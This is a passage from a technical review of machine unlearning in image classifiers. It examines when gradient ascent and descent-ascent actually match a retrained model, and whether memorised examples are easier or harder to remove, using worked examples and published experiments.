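The FashionMNIST network left its first minimum while still training on all the same images, so leaving removed no data. In Chang and Khanna's theory, leaving the minimum under descent-ascent is enough for unlearning to succeed. Other researchers also require the model to end up where training on the retain set alone would have taken it.

Forget-set loss and distance in parameter space are common measures, as Chang and Khanna argue, but other theoretical analyses use them to compare a model with a retrained one. Ding and colleagues compare the two models' losses on the forget set after fine-tuning, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compare the weights from descent-ascent with those from retraining. Without that comparison, a large loss or distance shows only that the model has changed. A model also doesn't always need to leave the old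 solution, because the retrained model is sometimes the same as the original.

### Forget sets drawn at random

Suppose the forget set is a random sample of the training data. A retrained model has seen neither these examples nor the test examples, and both come from the same source, so it should do about equally well on each. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues state this as a bound. If the forget set has $|F|$ examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its test accuracy by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

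$$2\exp(-2|F|\epsilon^2).$$

For 1,000 examples, a difference of five percentage points has a probability of at most 1.3%. With only ten examples, the bound gives no useful limit on the probability of differences below about 19 points.

If a classifier retrained without the forget set gets 90% of new pictures right, it will also get about 90% of a large random forget set right. A method that pushes accuracy on the forget set towards zero moves the model away from the retrained one, and usually damages its test accuracy too. This criticism applies to methods that deliberately worsen performance on the forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt certified methods, which don't try to do this.

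Chang and Khanna's test on CIFAR-10 shows why the reference matters. They ran descent-ascent on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a tenth of the training pictures as the forget set. After 450 steps, the average loss on those pictures had risen from about 0.002 to between 2.5 and 5.6, depending on how much noise they had added to the inputs. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, a model that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. The table has no figure for a retrained model, but if the forget set was random, a retrained model that classifies new pictures reasonably well should have a loss below 2.3 on it. In that case, the high losses are more likely to be overshooting than successful removal.

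### Descent-ascent in logistic regression

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also study a linear classifier whose long-run limits have exact formulas. Labels are +1 or −1, and the loss on an example is $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, a simpler stand-in for the logistic loss. Descent-ascent then minimises

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F} e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

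where $R$ is the retain set, $F$ the forget set and $\lambda$ the strength of the ridge penalty, which acts like weight decay.

Each example lies along one of several orthogonal directions, with $y$ times its input equal to 1 on that direction. The weights can therefore be worked out one direction at a time. Suppose direction $j$ has $R_j$ retained and $F_j$ forgotten examples, and the whole dataset has $|D|$. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation of the form $w e^{w} = z$, whose solution is the Lambert function $W(z)$. The three solutions are

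$$w_{\text{original}} = W\!\left(\frac{R_j+F_j}{\lambda |D|}\right),\quad w_{\text{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{R_j}{\lambda |R|}\right),\quad w_{\text{DA}} = W\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{R_j}{|R|}-\frac{F_j}{|F|}\right]\right).$$

In the simplest case, all the data lie along one direction, so the forgotten points are copies of the retained ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the original and retrained weights are both $W(10)$, about 1.75, so correct unlearning would leave the weight unchanged. But the two average losses in the descent-ascent objective cancel, leaving only the penalty, which drives the weight to 0. The model then scores every input as zero and can't classify anything. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight shrinks by 1% a step and every step increases the error, so stopping early only limits the damage. Weighting descent at 0.7 and ascent at 0.3 moves the limit to $W(4)$,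 about 1.20, which is still worse than the original.

The result depends on what share of each direction's examples is in the forget set. The table gives the weights for a direction with 20 of the 100 training examples, when the developer must remove ten examples in total and $\lambda$ is again 0.1.

| Forgotten examples among the 20 | Original | Retrained | Descent-ascent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
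| 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.61 | falls without bound |

With one forgotten example among the 20, retraining raises the weight slightly and descent-ascent lowers it a lot, so descent-ascent ends farther from the retrained model than the original model was. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens when the forgotten share of the direction's examples is within a certain range. If the forget set is a fraction $p$ of all the data, their condition amounts to a share between $p^2$ and $p$, here between 1% and 10%. The main text mentions only the upper limit, but the proof needs both.

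When half the examples on the direction must be forgotten, descent-ascent first moves towards the retrained value of 0.61. It passes that value on its way down, so a developer who stopped at that moment would succeed. The two-parameter model is the extreme case, because its forget example is the only one on its direction.

The wrong-way movement also depends on the loss being an average. With fewer examples in the average, each one counts for more against the fixed penalty, so retraining raises the weight in the table's second row. If the loss were a sum, removing examples would always lower the weight, and descent-ascent would pass through the retrained value before overshooting. Losses are usually averaged, so the result is relevant to practice, but it concerns a direction along which the original model was already close to the retrained one.

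The limit would be wrong even without that convention. At the retrained model, the gradients of the retain loss and the penalty cancel. The ascent term adds another gradient, which is zero only if the forget set's average gradient is zero there. Descent-ascent with a fixed weight on ascent therefore generally can't converge to the retrained model, however long it runs. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues find that alternating the steps instead of combining them gives nearly the same limit for small learning rates, with the penalty counted twice.

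They also let the directions overlap, with retained inputs $(1, \epsilon)$ and forgotten inputs $(\epsilon, 1)$. This case has no exact formula, so they bound the solutions and compute numerically where descent-ascent is harmful. It is again harmful over a range of forget-set sizes, and this range is wider when the developer has to forget a larger fraction of the data.

### A minimum that fine-tuning can't leave

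A developer might run descent-ascent and then repair the damage by training on the retain set. This works in logistic regression with a penalty, because the retain loss has only one minimum. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example of a two-parameter nonlinear classifier where it fails.

The data are 14 points on a line: five negative at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The classifier uses each point's position and its square, and the best solution gets 13 points right, missing only the one at 3. The developer has to make the classifier forget two of the four points at 4. Retraining on the other 12 gives almost the same solution, with 11 right.

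In descent-ascent, the two forgotten points at 4 cancel the two retained points there, so that position has no effect on the objective. The best solution gets the other ten points right and both retained points at 4 wrong. It is also a local minimum of the retain loss, so later fine-tuning stays there. This meets Chang and Khanna's standard for removal, because the model has permanently left its original solution. But the original model needed almost no change to meet the retraining standard, and descent-ascent has made it worse.

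Mavrothalassitis and colleagues accept that a different balance between ascent and descent would avoid this outcome, but point out that a similar counterexample exists for any fixed balance. If ascent steps are twice as large, for instance, one forgotten point cancels two retained ones. The developer would have to know the data well enough to choose a balance that avoids all such cancellations.

### Tests on image classifiers

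For deep networks, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues measured the distance from retraining with KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". The measure comes from Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*. A classifier's margin on a picture is how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. On any one picture, 100 retrained models give a spread of margins, and 100 unlearned models give another. KLoM compares the two distributions, $P$ for the retrained models and $Q$ for the unlearned ones:

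$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_m P(m)\log\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}.$$

The score is zero if the distributions are identical. If both were bell curves of the same width, a score of 2 would mean their centres were two standard deviations apart. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report the 95th percentile over pictures, separately for the forget, retain and validation sets, so failures on more than 5% of the pictures in a set raise the reported score even if the average is good.

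Georgiev and colleagues designed KLoM partly to fix a weakness in an earlier test, U-LiRA, which measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten examples from new ones using the model's outputs. A model that guesses at random passes U-LiRA because it treats both groups alike, but it scores badly on KLoM because retrained models don't guess. Georgiev and colleagues add that any useful model could serve as a reference, even one from a different training procedure, as long as the forget set had no influence on it. This loosens the retraining standard, but merely leaving the old solution is still not enough to meet it.

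Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used ResNet-9s, a small type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They tried 35 settings of pure ascent and 48 of descent-ascent on each of nine forget sets. Three sets were random samples of 10, 100 and 500 pictures. They chose the other six using an influence matrix, which estimates how much each training picture affects the prediction on every other. These sets contained the pictures that scored highest on the matrix's first or second principal component, its main patterns of variation. The largest of them also included the lowest scorers.

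Most runs either barely changed the original model or ruined it. Results were worst for the highly influential pictures of the first component, where no run showed any sign of unlearning. On random sets, some ascent runs brought the forget-set score closer to that of retraining, but the models got significantly worse. Results were best on a second-component set, where some descent-ascent runs improved the forget-set score without breaking the model. These runs used about 25% of the computation of full retraining to remove 100 pictures, or 0.2% of the data.

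Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the hardest sets also contain unusually influential pictures. The researchers say it is still unclear which correlations do the most harm, and suggest measuring the influence between the two sets to find out.

The choice of dataset can also make a weak method look good. Many pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are near-duplicates. When the forget set is a tenth of MNIST, the original model's KLoM is 1.79 on the forget set and 1.65 on the retain set, so a method that does nothing appears to have worked. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between the original and retrained models before testing any method.

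### Ascent without a target

Because of the missing-targets problem, a few successful ascent runs are weak evidence. Ascent doesn't stop when an example's loss reaches the retrained model's.

Adding a second forget direction to the two-parameter model shows how much the right stopping times can differ. Suppose one forgotten input has length 1 and the other length 2, each in its own direction, with targets that put both weights at 1 in the original model. Both weights are 0 in the retrained model. If both start at 0.99, with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the distance from 1 grows by 1.5% a step for the first weight and 6% for the second, because the loss on the longer input has four times the curvature.

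The second weight reaches 0 at about step 79, when the first is still at 0.97. The first reaches 0 at about step 309, and by then the second is near −660,000. A real network wouldn't follow this quadratic approximation so far, but Georgiev and colleagues describe the same combination of undershooting and overshooting in practice.

If a developer tries enough settings and stopping times, some run will end up close to the retrained model by chance. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". On the set of ten random pictures, some ascent runs scored well on KLoM without damaging the model. But finding those runs required their KLoM scores. Computing the scores requires retrained models, and a developer who had those wouldn't need to unlearn.

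Georgiev and colleagues estimate the targets first. Their method, Datamodel Matching, uses data attribution, which predicts how a model's outputs depend on its training set. One way to build such a predictor is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula for the output on each example, with one coefficient for every training example. Removing the forget set's coefficients gives an estimate of what a model retrained without that set would output. The developer then fine-tunes the original model to match these estimates on a sample that includes forgotten examples.

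This method still optimises from the original model, but it stops changing the model once the outputs match the predicted targets. On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a larger image dataset, Georgiev and colleagues came close to the KLoM of retraining with much less computation per request. That comparison leaves out much of the preparation, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues question whether the method scales once all the computation is counted. Any error in the predicted targets also carries over to the unlearned model.

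### When one ascent step is enough

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that ascent can work if the step has the right size. They rely on a known result about classifiers trained with the logistic or exponential loss. For linear models and simple ReLU networks (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), long training takes the weights towards the direction of a solution to

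$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(\theta,x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $N(\theta, x)$ is the model's output. More precisely, the direction satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every smooth solution of such a problem must meet. For a linear model, they imply that

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

so each example makes a separate contribution to the weights. The loss gradient on example $l$ points along $y_l x_l$, up to sign. A single ascent step of the right size therefore subtracts exactly $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and leaves the other contributions in place.

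If the two-parameter model is a classifier with both labels equal to +1, this solution is $(1, 1)$. Forgetting the second example subtracts $(0, 1)$ and gives $(1, 0)$, the retrained direction. A step half as large gives $(1, 0.5)$, and one twice as large gives $(1, -1)$. In a linear model with independent inputs, the developer can find $\lambda_l$ by decomposing the original weights, so the target is available in this setting. Each forgotten example needs its own coefficient.

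The remaining contributions are nearly right only if the examples barely interact. For a linear model with $m$ training examples, Melamed and colleagues assume that every input has a squared length within 10% of 1 and that the dot product of any two is at most $\epsilon_d/4m$, with $\epsilon_d$ below 0.1. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, the limit is $\epsilon_d/4mn$, with $\epsilon_d$ at most 0.01. With ten examples and 100 units, the dot product can be at most 0.0000025. Random inputs in 1,000 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.03, so the guarantee covers only extremely high-dimensional data. The method may also work outside the proof's conditions. In an experiment with ten points in 1,000 dimensions, the predicted step size worked well, and step sizes far from it worked less well.

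Melamed and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as weights that approximately satisfy the KKT conditions for the retain set. A linear model has only one such direction in the limit, so meeting this criterion implies that the model closely matches the retrained classifier. A network can have several such directions, and retraining might reach a different one than unlearning does. They therefore describe their criterion as a necessary condition.

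Much of the apparent conflict with Mavrothalassitis and colleagues comes from different data and different measures. The failures they report occur when forgotten and retained examples share directions, while the proof of success assumes that they hardly do. The proof's measure also excludes the length of the weight vector, which doesn't affect which class these models choose. In the one-direction example, a fall in the weight from 1.75 to 0.1 would count as no change by this measure, because the classifier makes the same decisions until the weight reaches zero. Neither result supports running ascent indefinitely, because the proof covers a single calibrated step, and further steps on the same example would take the model past the target.

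### The same outputs from different features

A model that matches the retrained model's outputs may still produce them differently. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) compares the features that unlearned and retrained networks compute before their last layer, the prediction head, which combines the features into an output.

Suppose that on some input the retrained model has a feature value of 1 and a head weight of 1, and the unlearned model has values of 2 and 0.5, so both output 1. If we train only the heads for one step on that input, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an output gradient of 1, the head weights fall to 0.9 and 0.3, and the outputs become 0.9 and 0.6. More generally, Dolgova and colleagues prove that if two models agree on a set of examples, their total disagreement after single head updates, suitably scaled, equals the squared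 difference between their matrices of feature dot products. A KLoM score of zero therefore wouldn't guarantee that the models still agree after further training.

They also show that unlearning may require a model to learn something new. In their construction, every example has a shortcut, a number that directly gives the label. Each example also has a pair of ±1 values whose product matches the label in the retain set and has the opposite sign in the forget set. The values are scaled so that the two sets' effects cancel in the full dataset, however small the forget set is. The original model therefore learns only the shortcut. A model retrained on the retain set learns the product, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison.

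The analysis follows three methods as training time grows without limit. Training on the forget set with random labels leaves the shortcut important, even when combined with training on the retain set. The ratio between the strength of the shortcut and the strength of the feature the original model lacked converges to $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ here is the forget set's share of the data. For a 1% forget set, the limit is 49.5, compared with zero after retraining.

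Ascent on the forget set reaches the retrained model's ratio. The product has the opposite sign in the forget set, so raising the loss there makes the model learn the relationship that holds in the retain set. But if the shortcut is strong or the initial weights are small, ascent can need nearly as many steps as retraining. In the one-direction regression, the forget set agreed with the retain set, so ascent destroyed what the model had to keep. The optimiser left the original solution in both cases, but it approached the features that retraining selects only in the present example.

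Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight methods on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, removing 20 of the 100 classes. To see which features had survived, they froze each network, trained a new head to recognise flower species and measured its accuracy. They also scored how many of the retrained networks' features were missing on the flower pictures. The table gives some of the results.

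| Model | Missing-feature score | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence-based unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ (descent-ascent) | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

None of the eight methods had a better missing-feature score than the original model. This comparison favours the original, because the score doesn't penalise a model for keeping features that should have disappeared. When Dolgova and colleagues counted both kinds of error on the forgotten classes, they found that influence-based unlearning had stayed close to the original model, while other methods had moved far from it without getting close to the retrained one. Most of the eight still did well on standard unlearning measures.

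The mismatch appears to cause some of the difference in later behaviour. Dolgova and colleagues restored one method's missing features step by step, and the new heads recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pet breeds. Adding random features didn't have the same effect. Removing the surplus features as well made the model behave more like a retrained one in a relearning test. These corrections need features from retrained networks, so they help diagnose a failed method but can't replace retraining.

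## Whether memorised examples are easier or harder to remove

A model memorises a training example when it fits something specific to that example instead of a pattern the example shares with others. Chang and Khanna conclude that memorised examples are easier to remove than typical ones, but they were harder to remove in most experiments that compared the unlearned model with a retrained one.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure memorisation with a score that Vitaly Feldman proposed. For an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ in a dataset $D$, it is

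$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } D}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } D\setminus i}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The earlier picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores close to 1. An ordinary cat picture scores close to 0, because the model labels it correctly with or without training on it. The score measures the effect of one deletion at a time, so it can miss examples that a model memorises together. If two nearly identical pictures have the same wrong label, each scores low because the model can learn the label from the other, but deleting both changes the model's answer.

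### The argument from orthogonal noise

Chang and Khanna define memorisation as fitting directions in the data that are unrelated to the main signal. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so examples that a model fits through their noise should curve the loss in different directions, which means low coherence. In their theory, low coherence makes the original minimum easier to leave.

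They develop the argument with artificial data. Each input has two halves. One half, chosen at random, contains $y\mu$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $\mu$ is a signal vector common to all examples. The other half contains fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The classifier is a small convolutional network that applies the same ReLU filters to both halves and trains until it fits the data almost perfectly. The signal-to-noise ratio is

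$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{s\sqrt{d}},$$

where the denominator is roughly the length of a noise vector. At a high ratio, the network can classify by the signal, which also works for new examples. At a low ratio, it fits the training data mostly through each example's noise, which is useless for new ones.

A linear model that adds the two halves together shows why the ratio could matter. Multiplying each input by its label turns every example into $\mu$ plus its own noise, and the cosine between two examples is then about $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, or 0.01 at a ratio of 0.1 and 0.9 at a ratio of 3. With squared error, 50 examples and enough dimensions that the overlap between noise vectors is negligible, the ordinary coherence is about 1.5 at the lower ratio and 45 at the higher one.

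### What Theorem 3.9 establishes

Theorem 3.9 is meant to prove this link for the convolutional network. Chang and Khanna derive one upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the coherence matrix and another on the largest curvature of any retain-forget pair, then divide the first by the second. Up to constants, the result is

$$n_r n_f\;\frac{1+\left(1+2\sqrt{C'_r C'_f}\right)\text{SNR}^2}{1+\text{SNR}^2},$$

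where $C'_r$ and $C'_f$ are the weights of the retained and forgotten Hessians in each pair and add up to 1. (This follows the proof, since the printed theorem has a misplaced bracket in the second bound.) The expression rises from $n_r n_f$ at very low ratios to $n_r n_f(1+2\sqrt{C'_r C'_f})$ at very high ones.

This is much weaker than the claim it should support. The two limits differ by at most a factor of two, and the unspecified constants could easily exceed that. Dividing one upper bound by another also doesn't give an upper bound on coherence, because the true denominator may be far below its bound. Even the lower limit, $n_r n_f$, is the coherence of examples that all curve the loss in a single direction, so the theorem doesn't show that memorisation reduces alignment.

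The trouble arises because the proof replaces the overlap between two noise vectors with the product of their lengths. With 1,000 dimensions and $s = 1$, the overlap is typically around 30 and the product around 1,000. The proof therefore never uses the near-orthogonality of noise, on which the whole argument depends. The linear example suggests that a sharper proof might succeed.

Proving that memorised data have low coherence wouldn't prove that they are easier to forget. In the earlier example of Dexter and colleagues' condition, with 100 examples, SGD left the minimum once the average curvature exceeded 0.46 for orthogonal examples and 46 for aligned ones. But averaging over 100 orthogonal examples divides each one's curvature by 100, so each example needs a curvature of 46 in both cases. Low coherence lowers the average curvature as much as it lowers the threshold. In the version for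 unlearning, with equal sets and $\alpha = 0.3$, orthogonal examples would need about twice the curvature of aligned ones. Low coherence helps only if the average curvature stays fixed, as it did in Chang and Khanna's synthetic test, and Theorem 3.9 doesn't constrain that average.

The better argument for their conclusion is the average step of descent-ascent, which nothing opposes when a forgotten example has a direction to itself.

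### Two experiments with noisy data

To test the link, Chang and Khanna trained the small network on 50 examples, varying the signal strength and using between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. They took a low training loss and a high error on 1,000 new examples as the sign of memorisation. They then made 25 of the training examples the forget set and ran 90 steps of descent-ascent with batches of 5, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.3$, averaging the results over 20 repeats. The loss on the forget set was highest in the settings where the network had memorised most.

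Perfect unlearning would produce the same pattern. A retrained network should do about as badly on the forget set as on other new examples, so its forget loss would be high wherever the test error is high. The experiment therefore can't show whether some data are easier to forget or whether there is more to forget about them. The number of dimensions also affects the speed of ascent. The squared length of the noise is about $d$, so at the same loss, one ascent step at 1,100 dimensions changes a forgotten example's output through its noise about 11 times as much as one step at 100.

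In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, Chang and Khanna added Gaussian noise to make the network memorise more. The table shows the mean loss on the forget set and its standard deviation.

| Step | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.56 ± 0.56 | 1.49 ± 0.98 |
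| 400 | 1.44 ± 1.56 | 2.39 ± 1.28 | 5.51 ± 1.87 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

Only the noisiest setting differs clearly from the others. The other two differ by 0.43 at step 450, well within one standard deviation, and the model with variance 0.3 had the lower loss at four of the nine checkpoints after the start. The difference between the noisiest and least noisy models is also one of speed, since the noisiest was already at a loss of 2.45 by step 350 and the least noisy reached 2.50 at step 450. A delay of about 100 steps in such a short run is little evidence about the long-run limit.

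Without the loss on the retain set, it isn't clear whether the noisier models forgot the chosen pictures or just got worse at everything. The three settings are also hard to compare without a retrained model. Noisier pictures are probably harder to classify for a model that hasn't trained on them, so the correct loss after unlearning may differ between the settings.

### Difficulty measured against a retrained model

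Zhao and colleagues score unlearning by how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matches the retrained one's. Their "tug-of-war" score is

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies on that set. A perfect match scores 1.

On this measure, the right amount of forgetting depends on the examples. Suppose a retrained model gets 20% of a memorised forget set right and 98% of a typical one, and the original model gets both entirely right. If the other accuracies match, doing nothing scores 0.20 on the memorised set and 0.98 on the typical one. Reducing forget accuracy to zero scores 0.80 and 0.02, respectively.

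Zhao and colleagues built forget sets from the 3,000 examples with the lowest memorisation scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Most unlearning methods did worse as memorisation increased. Methods that train on wrong labels for the forget set did better as memorisation increased, because they pushed accuracy on typical examples below the retrained model's, which Zhao and colleagues call "overforgetting".

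Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of entanglement, which is how much the retain and forget sets overlap in the network's embeddings, the features just before its last layer. The score divides the spread within each set by the distance between the sets' averages, so more overlap gives a higher score. On CIFAR-10, they built forget sets with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on highly entangled sets, and relabelling did very badly. They suggest that forcing a forgotten picture into the wrong class also moves retained pictures with similar embeddings into that class.

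The entanglement result is consistent with Chang and Khanna's claim that overlap between the sets makes unlearning harder. But the forget sets chosen by memorisation all had fairly high entanglement, including the most memorised one, so memorised examples weren't clearly separate from the rest, at least in the embeddings. Curvature could still separate them, since it depends on every layer.

#### Steps needed to match retraining

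Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, ask how long further training must run for each example. They start from Chien and colleagues' analysis of noisy training, in which the divergence from retraining shrinks exponentially, but replace the worst-case starting divergence with a bound $P(x)$ for the particular example $x$. This per-instance privacy loss adds up contributions from all training steps, and each contribution grows with the length of the example's gradient. If training had time to reach its stationary distribution, the number of steps that guarantees a divergence below $\tau$ grows like

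$$\log\frac{P(x)}{\tau}.$$

An example with ten times the privacy loss therefore needs only a fixed number of extra steps. This is an upper bound, so on its own it doesn't prove that examples with high privacy loss take longer.

In experiments by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, forget sets with higher average privacy loss took more epochs of fine-tuning to unlearn, with or without added noise. They formed five forget sets of 1,000 pictures with different average privacy losses and trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They then fine-tuned on the retain set until the model came within 5% of the retrained one on measures such as forget-set accuracy and membership inference, with ten runs per setting. Privacy loss also correlated strongly with a proxy for memorisation that takes little compute and is based on the model's average confidence in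 an example during training.

They then examined the loss along the straight line in parameter space between each model and a retrained one, after accounting for differences in the order of the networks' units. Before fine-tuning, high-privacy-loss sets had a larger barrier, meaning the loss rose further above the level expected from the two endpoints. After fine-tuning, the barriers were about as low as those between two retrained models. This fits the view that further training removes data, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that forgotten atypical pictures can return even after the model's accuracy has matched that of a retrained model.

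Their theory covers one example at a time. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues applied existing bounds to whole forget sets, the bounds didn't distinguish between sets that took different amounts of time to remove in practice.

#### When forgetting too much raises the score

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) repeated the comparison across memorisation levels with ResNet-50s and forget sets of about 5% of the training data. The table gives some of its tug-of-war scores, in percent, for models trained and unlearned with ordinary SGD. NegGrad is descent-ascent. SalUn trains on wrong labels but changes only selected weights. SCRUB keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's on the retain set and moves them away on the forget set.

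| Method and dataset | High memorisation | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad, ImageNet | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| NegGrad, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| SalUn, ImageNet | 45.0 | 71.8 | 95.0 |
| SalUn, CIFAR-100 | 69.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| SCRUB, CIFAR-100 | 58.4 | 76.1 | 12.7 |

Descent-ascent found memorised examples harder to remove on both datasets. SalUn did best on them in Zhao and colleagues' tests but not in these, though the two studies calculate their scores differently. Tang and Khanna use signed differences instead of absolute ones, so a method scores higher if its forget accuracy falls below the retrained model's. In the earlier example, reducing a typical forget set's accuracy from 98% to zero would multiply the score by 1.98 instead of 0.02. A retrained model already gets nearly all low-memorisation examples right, so SCRUB's forget accuracy on them can't be much higher.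 Its score of 12.7 must therefore come mainly from damage to retain and test accuracy.

Tang and Khanna also argue that overfitting can help remove specific examples. Their method divides the weights into two parts. It trains one with sharpness-aware minimisation to preserve performance on the retain set, and overfits the other to the forgetting objective. With one setting, the score for highly memorised ImageNet examples rose from 78.8 to 86.5, though this signed score also rises when the model forgets too much.

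Their results allow a rough test of Chang and Khanna's claim. Sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the memorisation of noise, so if the claim is right, unlearning should work less well on models trained with it. For descent-ascent on CIFAR-100, the average score was 81.8 after ordinary training and 72.8 after sharpness-aware training, as predicted. However, an adaptive variant scored 84.8 at one setting and 80.4 at another. On ImageNet the differences were about one point or less.

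#### Examples that are easy to learn

In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between how easily a model learns an example and how easily that example can be removed. They measured ease of removal by the number of unlearning steps an example needed before its influence fell below a threshold. Across 60 runs on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and film reviews, its rank correlation with ease of learning was about 0.2 or less in either direction.

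To estimate how strongly an example holds the parameters in place, they use

$$\text{UGS}(x,y) = \left\|H^{-1}\nabla \ell(x,y)\right\|,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss and $\nabla\ell$ is the example's gradient. In the earlier model that fits the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 10, this is 7.5 for the outlier and 2.5 for each zero, and deleting the outlier does move the mean three times as far.

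Pan and colleagues conclude that the easiest examples to fit are often the hardest to delete. The correlations between the two are too weak to support this, and their curvature measurements suggest the reverse. On CIFAR-10, examples with high curvature tended to be harder to learn (a correlation of −0.42 with ease of learning) and, by their interpretation, harder to forget (+0.57). Under their formal definition of forgettability, the second correlation would instead mean that these examples were easier to forget, but a separate plot is consistent with their interpretation, since the estimated parameter shift also increased with curvature.

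They also trained models with a penalty that makes this sensitivity more even across examples. Unlearning time on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.84 to 1.04 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy, so the difficulty of unlearning may depend on how a model is trained as well as on the data. However, the timings need checking, because retraining for the 200 epochs they describe in the reported 12.7 seconds would mean processing more than 700,000 images a second on a laptop.

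### Why the findings can both be true

The same data can look easy or hard to remove in the earlier linear model. The model has one retained and one forgotten input, each of length 1 and with target 1. If it is trained from zero on the retained example alone, its prediction for the forgotten input is the cosine between the two inputs. The original model has memorised the forgotten example completely if the cosine is 0, but at 0.99, training on the retained example alone is nearly enough to predict the forgotten target.

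The table compares two step counts. The first, repeated from earlier, is the number of steps descent-ascent takes to enlarge a small displacement a thousandfold. The second is the number of steps weight decay takes to bring the forgotten prediction within 0.001 of the retrained one. The learning rate is again 0.1 and the decay strength 0.01. The figures leave out the slight shrinkage that decay causes in both models' predictions.

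| Cosine | Retrained prediction | Descent-ascent: steps to leave | Weight decay: steps to match retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 234 | 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 286 | 6,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 839 | 4,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 6,784 | 2,300 |

The model stops fitting the memorised example soonest, but further training takes longest to remove it. Weight decay is slowest on this example because its prediction has farthest to fall, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of that distance, as in Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' bound. The typical example is hard to remove with descent-ascent, but its prediction needs to change by only 0.01. Chang and Khanna's experiments measure how fast the forget loss rises, while most of the others measure how close the model gets to a retrained one, so their results on difficulty can differ without contradiction.

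This suggests treating the two kinds of example differently, which Zhao and colleagues tried on a CIFAR-10 forget set with 1,000 examples from each of three levels of memorisation. Fine-tuning on the retain set to remove all 3,000 at once scored 0.849 on their tug-of-war measure. Removing the three groups one after another raised the score to 0.937, whereas doing the same with three random groups of the same size scored 0.712. The best score, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised examples alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised.

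Doing nothing scores well because the measure is based only on accuracy. A model can give the same answer as a retrained one but with more confidence because it trained on the example, and a membership inference attack could detect that extra confidence. A developer who must certify that someone's data are gone can't skip an example just because the model would have got it right without training on it.

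## Whether removal is possible without the retained data

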